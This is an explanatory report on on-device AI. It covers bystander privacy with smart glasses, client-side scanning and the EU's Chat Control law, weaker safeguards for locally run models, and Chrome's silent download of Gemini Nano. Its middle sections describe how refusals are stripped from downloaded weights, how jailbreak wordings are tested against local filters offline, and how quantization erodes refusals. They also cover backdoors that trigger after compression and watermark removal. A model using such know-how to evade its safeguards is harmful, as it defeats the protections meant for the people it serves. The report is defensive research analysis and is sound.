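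The exemption protects the wearer but not the companies behind the glasses, which need their own legal basis for any processing they decide on, such as analysing the camera image to answer a question. The EDPB expects companies to struggle to get valid consent from bystanders, and regards consent obtained after the recording as invalid. A company can instead claim a legitimate interest, but the EDPB considers this especially hard to justify for AI training, which a bystander wouldn't expect. The Hamburg authority went further, concluding that if the wearer allows AI training, the wearer and Meta share responsibility for the data, and neither consent nor legitimate interest realistically covers the bystanders.

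British law gives people similar rights to see recordings of themselves, object to them and have them erased. To use these rights, people have to know they were recorded and find out who recorded them. Jonathan Wright, a lawyer quoted in MLex's *Expanding AI smart glasses market set to test UK privacy law*, points out that the law developed around visible equipment such as security cameras. A security camera can have a sign naming its operator, but a stranger wearing smart glasses on a train has no sign to identify them. The British regulator told MLex that it was not currently considering specific guidance for smart glasses.

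In the United States, the rules for recording sound are usually stricter than those for pictures. People may generally film in public places. Federal law lets people record a conversation if they are part of it or if at least one participant agrees, unless the purpose is a crime or similar wrong. California and several other states require everyone's consent when the conversation is confidential. An always-on device may not meet even the federal rule. For example, a pendant on a café table may pick up a private conversation between two people at the next table, when its owner isn't part of the conversation and neither of them has agreed to be recorded.

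The choice to opt out also usually belongs to the device's owner. Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026) notes that owners of AI glasses may be able to keep their data out of AI training, but the people they film may have no such choice. It compares this with American wiretapping cases over AI note-takers, in which perhaps only the meeting host could turn the tool off.

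Most of the legal action in Europe has not produced a ruling yet. HateAid, a German advocacy group, has filed a criminal complaint against Meta and companies that sell the glasses, and French prosecutors have opened at least one investigation into covert filming of women. In October 2026 a Dutch non-profit announced a lawsuit to have the glasses taken off the market, according to Cybernews' *EU privacy watchdog raises concerns over privacy risks of smart glasses*. The optician chain Hans Anders has suspended sales in the Netherlands and Belgium. In Britain, cinemas and the pub chain Wetherspoons have banned customers from wearing smart glasses. For now, these bans probably protect bystanders more directly than data protection law does, because staff can enforce them on the spot.

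### When a device inspects content for someone else

Smart glasses and screen histories serve their owners, whatever effect they have on other people. A device can also inspect its owner's content on behalf of someone else. One example is client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer checks messages or photos before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse in photos that iPhones were about to upload to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. In a toy version, a program shrinks a picture to eight grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A known image might give 10110010 and a compressed copy 10110011. If the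 program accepts one differing bit, it recognises the copy, but 9 of the 256 possible codes now count as a match. Real hashes are far longer, which makes chance matches rare, but allowing small differences always carries some risk of matching two different pictures.

Apple's photo-matching design required about 30 matches before its staff could decrypt the matching pictures and check them. If innocent photos matched by chance one time in a million, a library of 10,000 photos would produce 0.01 false matches on average, so 30 would be practically impossible. This assumes that the errors are independent, which may not hold if a library contains many near-identical photos of one scene. Apple also promised to match photos only against images that child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied.

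Security researchers had objections beyond the error rate. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, as arguing that client-side scanning amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every device. It checks everyone, without the suspect that a wiretap normally requires. Once a scanner is on every phone, a government can demand that it look for other material, and owners can't check the list of targeted material because it consists of codes. Offenders can also alter images to avoid a match. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule addressed some of these objections, but it was a company policy that a law could override. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

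The case for scanning begins with the victims, who can be harmed for years as images of their abuse circulate. A match can also lead the police to an offender nobody had suspected. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove such images, says that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, argues that searching only the accounts of existing suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. In March 2026, when the legal basis for voluntary scanning in the EU was about to expire, the head of Europol warned that investigations would suffer (*Europol fears a sharp slowdown*, Agence Europe).

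This case is much stronger for known images than for new ones or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. Detecting new images or grooming requires software to classify unfamiliar content. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A program that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 abusive messages and about 10 million innocent ones. Only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct, and staff would have to read the others to find it. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more abuse. In a letter of December 2026, more than 600 scientists argued that nobody can currently build a reliable system with error rates below a few percent, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They also argued that matching known images is less precise than its supporters claim. The IWF's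 chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

### The EU proposal at the start of December 2026

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that would let authorities order messaging services to search for abuse material. The orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, which can't read messages on their servers and would in practice have to scan them on users' devices. In November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that excluded encrypted messages from the orders. The member states could not agree, and in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed dropping mandatory orders, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

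Meanwhile, a temporary law allowed providers to scan messages voluntarily. It expired on 3 April 2026 after Parliament rejected an extension by one vote. In July the EU adopted new interim rules, which last until 3 April 2028 and don't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. They also rule out client-side scanning, which the previous rules had permitted, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan voluntarily. Providers decide whether to scan, and users have no say beyond choosing another service.

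The permanent law was still under negotiation at the start of December. At least nine countries wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, Parliament wanted searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance by a judge. In June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

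A paper leaked on 1 December put this in doubt. In it, Ireland, which now chairs the member states' negotiations, proposes to make voluntary scanning permanent and drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could let providers scan on the device, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Ireland also offers Parliament detection orders limited to individual users or parts of a service, while keeping voluntary scanning. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, which netzpolitik.org considered far from certain. If they fail, the interim rules and their ban on scanning encrypted messages continue until April 2028.

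### A warning that stays on the phone

On some Pixel phones, Gemini Nano can analyse a phone call as it happens and warn the owner if the caller talks like a fraudster. Google says this scam-call detection is off by default, plays a tone to alert the caller that it is on, and neither stores the conversation nor sends it to Google. It is technically very similar to client-side scanning, and differs mainly in who turns the system on and who learns the result.

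| System | Who turns it on | What it looks for | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Recall | The PC's user | Whatever the user searches for later | The user |
| Scam-call detection | The phone's owner | Signs of fraud in a call | The owner |
| Apple's 2021 plan | Apple, for everyone who uses iCloud Photos | Known abuse images | Apple's reviewers after about 30 matches, then a child-protection body |
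| Voluntary scanning under the EU's interim rules | The provider | Abuse material in unencrypted messages | The provider's reviewers, then the authorities |

These differences also affect how much harm a mistake does. After a false scam warning, the owner may hang up on a real bank employee and have to call back. Someone falsely reported for child abuse may lose their account or be visited by the police.

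Apple's Communication Safety feature, which blurs nude pictures that children receive or are about to send, also keeps the result on the device. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, wondered whether it would satisfy the EU's plans. A reader replied that it wouldn't, because it protects children from seeing or sending such pictures, while the EU wants to catch adults who share abuse material. The technical difference is small, though, since an update could make a phone report what it now only blurs or warns about. A user who trusts such a feature therefore also has to trust whoever controls its updates.

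### What the owner gains and others lose

For some people, an always-on assistant is more than a convenience. Glasses that describe a street or read a sign aloud can help a blind person get around alone, and live captions can let a deaf person follow a conversation. Scam detection can warn a frightened person during the call, whereas advice from the bank would come too late. In the 2000s, small clinical studies of SenseCam, a Microsoft camera worn around the neck, found that some people with severe memory loss remembered events better after looking through its pictures.

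The evidence on how always-on devices change other people's behaviour is mostly indirect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading habits under state surveillance may be a poor guide to how friends talk around someone wearing an always-on pendant. Unease about smart glasses makes a similar effect plausible, but complaints and surveys can't measure how much people hold back.

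The evidence that consent is weak is more solid, because it follows from how the devices work. People can't refuse a recording they don't notice. But the conflict with the owner's needs is sharper for some uses than for others. A blind person who asks what a sign says needs the answer once, and the glasses can discard the picture straight away. Live captions and scam warnings can also discard what they record once they've used it. A memory aid has to keep something to be useful. It could keep only its owner's words, but these often reveal what the other person said.

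## Which safeguards remain when the provider cannot see how a model is used?

A company that hosts a model can limit misuse in six main ways: check who opens an account, monitor requests, filter answers, limit how fast an account sends requests, ban the account, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. All six work because every request passes through the company's servers. When the model runs on a device, some of these safeguards can move into the device's software and others disappear.

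| Safeguard | Vendor-managed model | User-run model | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Weak: the vendor may know who owns the phone, but not who sent a request | None after the download | Weak: the maker may know the buyer, but not the user |
| Usage monitoring | None, if the vendor keeps no record of requests | None | Only if the product reports back |
| Output filters | Yes, on the device | Only if the user adds one | Yes, if the maker builds one in |
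| Rate limits | Possible, on the device | None beyond the speed of the hardware | Possible, on the device |
| Bans | Possible for an app or device, but the vendor rarely learns of misuse | None | Possible if the product is connected, but the maker rarely learns of misuse |
| Immediate fixes | With the next update | None for copies already downloaded | Only if the product can receive updates |

A vendor-managed model keeps the safeguards that a program can apply to one request at a time. For example, AICore can filter a prompt on an Android phone. Hosted providers also try to detect patterns across several requests that look harmless individually. AICore could do this only if the phone kept a history of requests, which would reduce the privacy that local AI offers the owner.

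An attacker can also test prompts against a local filter on a phone in flight mode without anyone noticing, whereas a hosted service may close an account after a few hundred rejected prompts. A wording that gets past the filter will probably work on other phones with the same version of the filter until the vendor updates it.

Makers of embedded models have an advantage because their products usually have a narrow purpose. A car's voice assistant can refuse every request unrelated to the journey, while a general assistant has to answer some questions about chemistry and computer security.

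### Why user-run models escape engineers and regulators

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, the peer-reviewed version of *AI Goes Off the Grid*, argues that local AI defeats both technical safeguards and public policy. The technical argument is that someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but none of the filters and monitoring around a hosted model. Anyone who has the weights can remove most of these refusals for less than $200, even from a model with 70 billion weights, with little loss of ability. Nobody outside can see that this has happened. Deleting the public copy doesn't help much either. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, took down a model that its creator had trained on hateful posts from the forum 4chan, but people could still download it elsewhere.

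Laws and voluntary commitments are designed for models operated by an identifiable company. A European regulator may never learn that people in its country run a model derived from one developed abroad. A duty to label AI-generated pictures has no effect on software that leaves out the label. A voluntary pledge that a few companies could sign would instead need every user's agreement. The authorities would have to monitor personal computers to find out whether someone runs a local model to analyse private data or make harmful fake images. Sokhansanj considers such monitoring impractical and a violation of individual rights.

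A small test in the article gives the argument only partial support. In May 2025 Sokhansanj sent some simple unsafe prompts to hosted and local models. The local models generally wrote election disinformation on request. The hosted ones refused, except Mistral's Le Chat, which complied for American elections but not for French ones. But when the prompts concerned violence against a government, the local models mostly refused too, except for a version of Qwen3-8B modified to remove its refusals. Sokhansanj doesn't present the test as a rigorous analysis, but it suggests that trained refusals can still work in a downloaded model if nobody tampers with them, though more reliably on some subjects than others. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who set out to do harm than for ordinary users. It also applies mainly to user-run models, since Google can still change the filters around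 Gemini Nano.

### Does compression weaken refusals?

Most people who run a model locally probably never alter its refusal training. But they usually run a compressed copy, often made by a third party, while the developer tested the original. If compression weakened refusals, many people could lose a safeguard without anyone intending it.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, with their 4-bit copies. In one test, each model received 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens of a willing reply to each, and had to continue the reply. In the other, it replied from the beginning to 400 jailbreak prompts, which use special wording to get around refusals. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The table shows each 4-bit copy's compliance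 rate minus the original's, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already started | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the two largest changes are statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Llama's compressed copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it didn't get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

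Changes on individual prompts mean little. The 4-bit Llama refused 54 jailbreak prompts that the original had answered, but it answered 13 that the original had refused, for a net increase of 41 refusals in 400 prompts. Even 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as the originals do, changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts in the first test, though those changes largely cancelled out.

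Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which copy had produced them. Based on these labels, the rise for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

The two models reacted in opposite ways because of the particular pattern of rounding errors in their weights, not because each has its own response to any disturbance. Kaya tested this by adding random errors of the same overall size as the rounding errors. These moved compliance by up to several points in either direction, but by almost nothing on average. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and halving them roughly halved it, to 5.8 points for Llama. The pattern of errors differs between compression formats. The Q4_K_M format of llama.cpp, a program for running local models, changed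 neither model's behaviour significantly, but another format with the same 5 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B comply 4.1 points more often. A user therefore can't predict from the number of bits whether a copy will refuse as often as the original.

Quantization may weaken refusals more in very small models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. When quantized to 4 bits, four of the eight refused significantly less often and none refused significantly more often. The largest drop was 18.5 percentage points, for SmolLM2-1.7B. At 8 bits, only SmolLM2-1.7B changed significantly, refusing 10.2 percentage points more often.

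A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to someone who wants to do harm. Software that searched for typical refusal phrases recorded an overall drop in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues then had two people label 100 replies and used the labels to correct the automatic counts. The corrected rise in harmful answers was only 2.6 points. An earlier version of the software had missed all of one model family's refusals that contained curly apostrophes, because its list of phrases used straight ones.

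Other results range from almost no change to a near-collapse. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which some formats, including 2-bit and 3-bit ones, changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while no model in the Q4_K_M format changed by more than 3 points. Abbas and colleagues cite Prasad and Pal (2026), who found that ordinary 4-bit compression was close to neutral for most models and had a smaller effect than the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens.

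The choice of model can also matter more than compression. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares how often five models refused harmful medical requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 16 bits, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than compression caused in any model. But two models lost a substantial share of their refusals at 4 bits, including Meditron-7B, whose rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%.

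Engineers can compress the key-value cache as well as the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of 320 harmful prompts with an uncompressed cache, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and only 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. A model's overall refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while its responses to many individual prompts change. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, but the model complied with a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused.

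These results suggest that refusals usually survive 8-bit and careful 4-bit compression, and that 2-bit compression is much riskier. Apple's 2025 model for phones has 2-bit weights, but Apple trained it to work at that precision, and neither Kaya nor Abbas and colleagues tested a model trained that way. Apple can at least test the exact version it ships, whereas someone who downloads a stranger's compressed copy often has to rely on tests of a different file.

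### Attacks on models stored on devices

Attackers can also reach a model on a device more easily than one in a data centre. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) review the research on such attacks. Most of it concerns image recognition and similar tasks in mobile apps, so it may be a poor guide to attacks on language models.

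An attacker can make a model produce the wrong output by altering its input, for example by adding a faint pattern to a picture. This works far better when the attacker has the model's file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that reconstructs models from real apps in a form an attacker can fully analyse. Attacks succeeded 89% of the time with that access and 10% of the time without it. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on the input less practical than attacks on the stored model, because a phone's owner normally controls the input. But the cameras in cars and always-on glasses also capture what other people put in front of them.

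A model stored on a device is at risk of theft and tampering. In one study, researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Google publishes Gemma 4's weights, so there is no need to steal them. But someone who stole a vendor-managed model could run it without the vendor's filters and remove its refusals, which would make it a user-run model that the vendor had never agreed to release.

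Tampering can leave a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the model misbehave only when it receives a chosen trigger. Researchers managed to insert one into the models of 54 of 116 Android apps. A backdoor can also stay inactive until the model is compressed, so a safety test of the original model wouldn't reveal it.

Attackers can also target the software around the model. Researchers compromised 82% of 320 apps by changing how the apps prepared pictures for the model, without altering the models. Malicious software that reads a language model's key-value cache could reconstruct a whole conversation. In another experiment, researchers trained a model so that the phone's chip couldn't use its energy-saving shortcuts. The model stayed accurate but used 14 to 21% more battery.

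Most research on defences is about protecting the model's owner. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found 44 papers on defences, and about two thirds of them address theft and related threats to intellectual property. None of the 44 addresses manipulated inputs or attacks on the battery, although 6 of the 17 papers on attacks study manipulated inputs. Only 5 of the defence papers cover language models.

Some defences have worked with real apps. MMGuard makes a model useless outside its own app. According to Huang and colleagues, it worked automatically in 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.45 seconds to start-up on average, but they warn that someone who controls the phone can dismantle such checks. THEMIS hides a mark of ownership in a model, which helps only after a theft. It succeeded for 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. TZ-LLM runs a language model in a secure enclave, which delays the first token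 by 5 to 28% and slows the rest of the answer by 1 to 5%. Huang and colleagues say that phones still lack widely used tools for running models in an enclave. The reviews seldom identify the phones used to test these defences.

### Safeguards that could travel with the model

If the provider can't supervise how people use a model, it has to build protection into the weights, ship it with the software or act before release.

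Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no such knowledge for users to unlock later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Their main weakness was that they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing help with hacking, because ordinary programming requires much of the same knowledge. Nor can it remove knowledge from models that people have already downloaded.

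Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards hard to remove from a model that may already have harmful knowledge. The developer simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights until the tampering fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) found that small changes to the attack could defeat this kind of protection, so a safeguard that withstands its designers' tests may still fail against other attacks.

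A device can also run a small safety model that checks prompts and answers. Meta's compressed Llama Guard 3 takes up about 440 MB and runs on an ordinary Android phone, so accuracy is a bigger problem than size. Abbas and colleagues tested the uncompressed version, with about 1 billion weights, on 86 replies that people had labelled. It caught 56% of the harmful ones, and only half of the replies it flagged were harmful. WildGuard, with 7 billion weights, caught 81%, and 79% of its flags were correct. But WildGuard would take about 3.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, as much as many phones can spare for the assistant itself. The replies came from very small models and were at most 64 tokens long, so both safety models might do better on clearer text. Someone who runs their own model can also leave the safety model out.

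Provenance marks can help people recognise harmful output later, but they don't prevent it. A watermarking program slightly biases the choice of words or pixels in a pattern that a matching detector recognises. Google said in May 2025 that its SynthID system had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content. Watermarking works as long as the company controls the software. With a user-run language model, the bias usually comes from the program that picks the tokens, not from the weights, so the user can run a program without it. Marks on pictures can also be removed, so a missing mark is not evidence that a person made the picture. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) reduced the best detection rate among the watermarks it attacked to 43%.

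In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and tests the model before each one. Before OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that this copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI itself rated below its "High" risk level. This is better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because an attacker would also retrain it. But OpenAI was testing its own product. Publishing the weights is also the last step of the release, and OpenAI can't reverse it if someone later finds a better way to train the model for those tasks.

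These measures fail in different ways, so a developer could combine several. Only data filtering has shown much resistance to someone who holds the weights and wants to misuse them, and only for a narrow field of knowledge.

### How much harm do local models add?

The case for restricting local models depends on what they add to the tools an attacker already has. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk. If a search engine or a hosted model would have served the attacker equally well, restricting local models prevents little harm. Kapoor and colleagues found that past research was not enough to establish the marginal risk, often because it lacked a comparison with such alternatives.

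Sokhansanj acknowledges that evidence on the misuse of local models is limited, partly because such misuse is hard to trace. In one well-documented case of propaganda, a Russian-backed outlet used GPT-3 and increased its daily output of articles 2.4 times. OpenAI hosted GPT-3, so central control didn't prevent this. But in February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-supported groups, including some from Russia and North Korea, had tried to use GPT-4 for hacking and deception. Had these groups used local models, neither company could have seen their requests. A report on the 2024 elections found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of the countries that voted, but in most cases the model couldn't be identified.

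The marginal risk probably differs between kinds of harm, and for propaganda it may be small by now. Local models from the generation of Llama 2, released in 2023, could already write election disinformation that people failed more than half the time to distinguish from human writing. Those models remain available, so restricting newer ones would change little.

For hacking, the marginal risk is probably larger and growing. Even a weak local model can help an attacker. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used a model without refusals to draft ransomware, then got more capable models with their refusals intact to make it work. The strongest closed models improved sharply at hacking in early 2026, and open-weight models have tended to follow within months. OpenAI's reassuring test of GPT-OSS came before that improvement, so it's weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

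Local models also protect people from censorship and surveillance. Someone in a country that blocks foreign AI services can bring in a model on a memory stick and use it without leaving a record on a company's server. But the model keeps the limits it was trained with. In Sokhansanj's test, Gemma 3 refused a prompt about overthrowing a government on the grounds that advocating revolution against any government, including China's, is illegal and unethical. A model that applied this rule consistently would also refuse to help peaceful dissidents. They might have to use a version with its refusals removed, the kind of model that worries regulators.

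Central monitoring has a political drawback even where it prevents harm. A company that monitors every request can also decide which subjects are off limits, and a government may demand its records. Sokhansanj compares the power of the largest technology companies to that of a state and regards local AI as a counterweight. That argument applies much more to models users run themselves than to vendor-managed ones, where the vendor still sets the rules, as Google does for Gemini Nano's filters.

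One compromise is to monitor only the most capable models closely. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for businesses that use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 moves toward this. The compromise leaves people free to use weaker models in private, but it protects against misuse of a given capability only until an open-weight model has the same capability.

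## Who can update, remove or switch off a model after it is installed?

A vendor that can't see how people use a model may still be able to replace or delete it. This became a public issue in May 2026 through a dispute over Google's Chrome browser. Hanff (2026) reported in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome had put a 4 GB file on his Mac without asking. The file, weights.bin, holds the weights of Gemini Nano, which Chrome uses for tasks such as scam detection and help with writing.

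Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes about privacy, found the file by accident. On 23 April he had set up a fresh Chrome profile for a program that visits websites and records what they do. The program loaded a page, waited five minutes and moved on, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. A few days later Hanff noticed that the profile had grown by 4 GB. He reconstructed what had happened from the macOS log of new and moved files, which Chrome can't edit. Chrome created a folder for the model at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moved the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome had also measured the computer's graphics memory to decide whether the machine qualified.

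Others confirmed the main facts. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how its reporter found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. The file appeared on the reporter's personal laptop soon after a Chrome update. When the reporter deleted the folder on the first Mac, the file came back within minutes. Android Authority reported that the deleted file also came back on Windows, after the browser restarted. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users’ devices?* rated the claim "mostly true" rather than fully true because only some desktop computers had received the model and users could remove it through a setting.

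It is less clear what started the download on Hanff's Mac. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome normally downloads the model when a website first calls one of the browser's AI functions, such as the summarizer. In a new profile with scam detection switched on, the download may start when a website merely checks whether such a function is available. Hanff's program was working through a list of 100 websites, and one of them may have made that check. But he also found an active Chrome setting, OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, which suggests that Chrome can start the download by itself. Either way, the owner did not request the model.

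### The off switch and the missing sentence

Google told Engadget that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024 and that the model supports scam detection without sending data to the cloud. In February 2026, Google began rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads and updates. Hanff seems to have overlooked this setting when he wrote that a deletion would last only if the user changed Chrome's hidden flags, had access to a company's policy tools or uninstalled the browser. According to Particle.news' *Chrome Is Downloading a 4GB On‑Device AI Model to Some PCs*, staff at the fact-checking site Snopes used the setting and the model did not return. On 8 May, however, Android Authority noted that some users still didn't have the setting.

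Hanff replied on his blog, That Privacy Guy, that Chrome showed him the setting only after it had installed the model. His evidence for this order is weaker than his evidence that the download happened. He found that one rollout flag controlled both the download and the settings page, so both would have become active at about the same time. Even in that case, an owner who wanted to prevent the download would have had to find the new settings page within minutes.

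Google also removed the phrase "without sending your data to Google servers" from the description of Chrome's on-device AI next to the switch. In another post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff offers three explanations: the statement was never accurate, Google plans to start sending data, or its lawyers didn't want to defend the promise. The change alone isn't enough to tell which is right. A more ordinary possibility is that the model runs locally while a feature built on it sends some result to a server. The "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar adds to the confusion because it sends queries to Google's servers and doesn't use the local model.

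Hanff's legal claims are his own opinion. The main one rests on the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. This claim depends largely on whether the model counts as part of the browser. Google could argue that scam detection is a security function, but Hanff points out that Chrome works without the file. He also alleges breaches of the GDPR, consumer law and Malta's criminal code. No regulator appears to have responded publicly yet.

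In August, Google improved its explanation by rewriting its Chrome help page to cover the downloads (Mehrotra, 2026, *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation with important answers to on-device AI*). Google now tells users that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free storage before it will install the model, although the model still takes up only about 4 GB (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*).

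### What happens to the model after the download

Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time it starts. It downloads the new version in the background and then replaces the old one, and a request running during the swap may fail. Each update downloads the whole model, because the weights can differ so much between versions that working out and applying only the changes would be slow. Hanff estimates that sending 4 GB causes about 0.06 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, or 30,000 tonnes if 500 million computers receive the file. The total is a guess because Google hasn't published the number of computers, and each update causes the same emissions again.

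According to Google, Chrome also deletes the model when free storage falls below a threshold, when an employer's policy turns the feature off, or when the computer or its user hasn't met Google's conditions for 30 days. Those conditions may include using the AI functions. Chrome can delete the model in the middle of a session, even if requests are in progress. After deleting the model, Chrome doesn't download it again until a website calls an AI function. If a user deletes the file by hand, Chrome evidently treats it as missing and replaces it.

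| | First download | Updates | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Can start it in the background | Chooses the version and the date | Sets the rules for automatic deletion |
| A website | Can start it by calling an AI function | No influence | No influence |
| An employer that manages the computer | Can prevent it | Can stop them by turning the feature off | Can remove the model by policy |
| The owner | Can start it by using a feature | Can stop them by turning the model off | Can use the setting, if Chrome shows it |

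An owner who likes the current version of Gemini Nano therefore can't keep it and refuse the next one, but has to either accept updates or go without the model.

### How a device checks an update

Google can replace the model on a great many computers because Chrome accepts its files without asking. Chrome therefore has to recognise Google's files reliably, or an attacker could use the same route. On Hanff's Mac, the small control file that tells Chrome which model to fetch had arrived over an unencrypted connection. That is less alarming than it sounds, because the package carries a digital signature that Chrome can check. A signature alone isn't enough, though. A careful device makes five checks before it installs anything:

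1. It checks the signature. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key and then recomputes the hashes.
2. It compares version numbers. An old release keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could offer last year's version, with a known weakness, to a device that already has a better one. This is a rollback attack. To prevent it, the device stores the number of the version it has and accepts only a higher one.
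3. It checks the expiry date. Somebody who controls the connection could hold back new releases and keep offering one that is newer than the device's version but already out of date.
4. It checks whether the publisher has revoked the signing key. After a theft, the publisher announces that the key is no longer valid, and devices should then refuse everything signed with it.
5. It checks compatibility, since a genuine update for different hardware or software may still break the device.

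If a device only accepts updates with a higher version number than the one installed, it won't go back to version 7 when version 8 turns out to be dangerous. The publisher has to sign the version 7 weights again and release them as version 9.

### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested these checks on the Raspberry Pi 5 that they also used for question-answering. They updated the assistant's knowledge instead of its weights, using knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of documents with a search index. The assistant takes passages from these documents to answer questions. They compared a program that checks only the signature and the hashes with one that makes all five checks.

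| Test attack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack built for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
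| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |

The simple program accepted six of the nine attacks. The layered program rejected all nine and took a median of 4.55 milliseconds to check a valid pack, compared with 4.53 for the simple one, so speed is no reason to leave out the extra checks. A model file would take longer because the device has to read the whole file to compute the hash. At 1 GB per second, a 4 GB model would take four seconds, which is a short delay for a check that runs once per update.

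An early version of the layered program failed one of these tests. It accepted a signature from any key it knew, then checked whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the pack. An attacker with a stolen, revoked key could therefore pass by signing with that key and naming the current one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake during review, corrected it and repeated the tests. Because they wrote both the attacks and the defence, the perfect score shows that the checks work against those nine attacks but may be weak evidence about others. They also assumed that an attacker can't reset the stored version number and that the list of revoked keys reaches the device unaltered.

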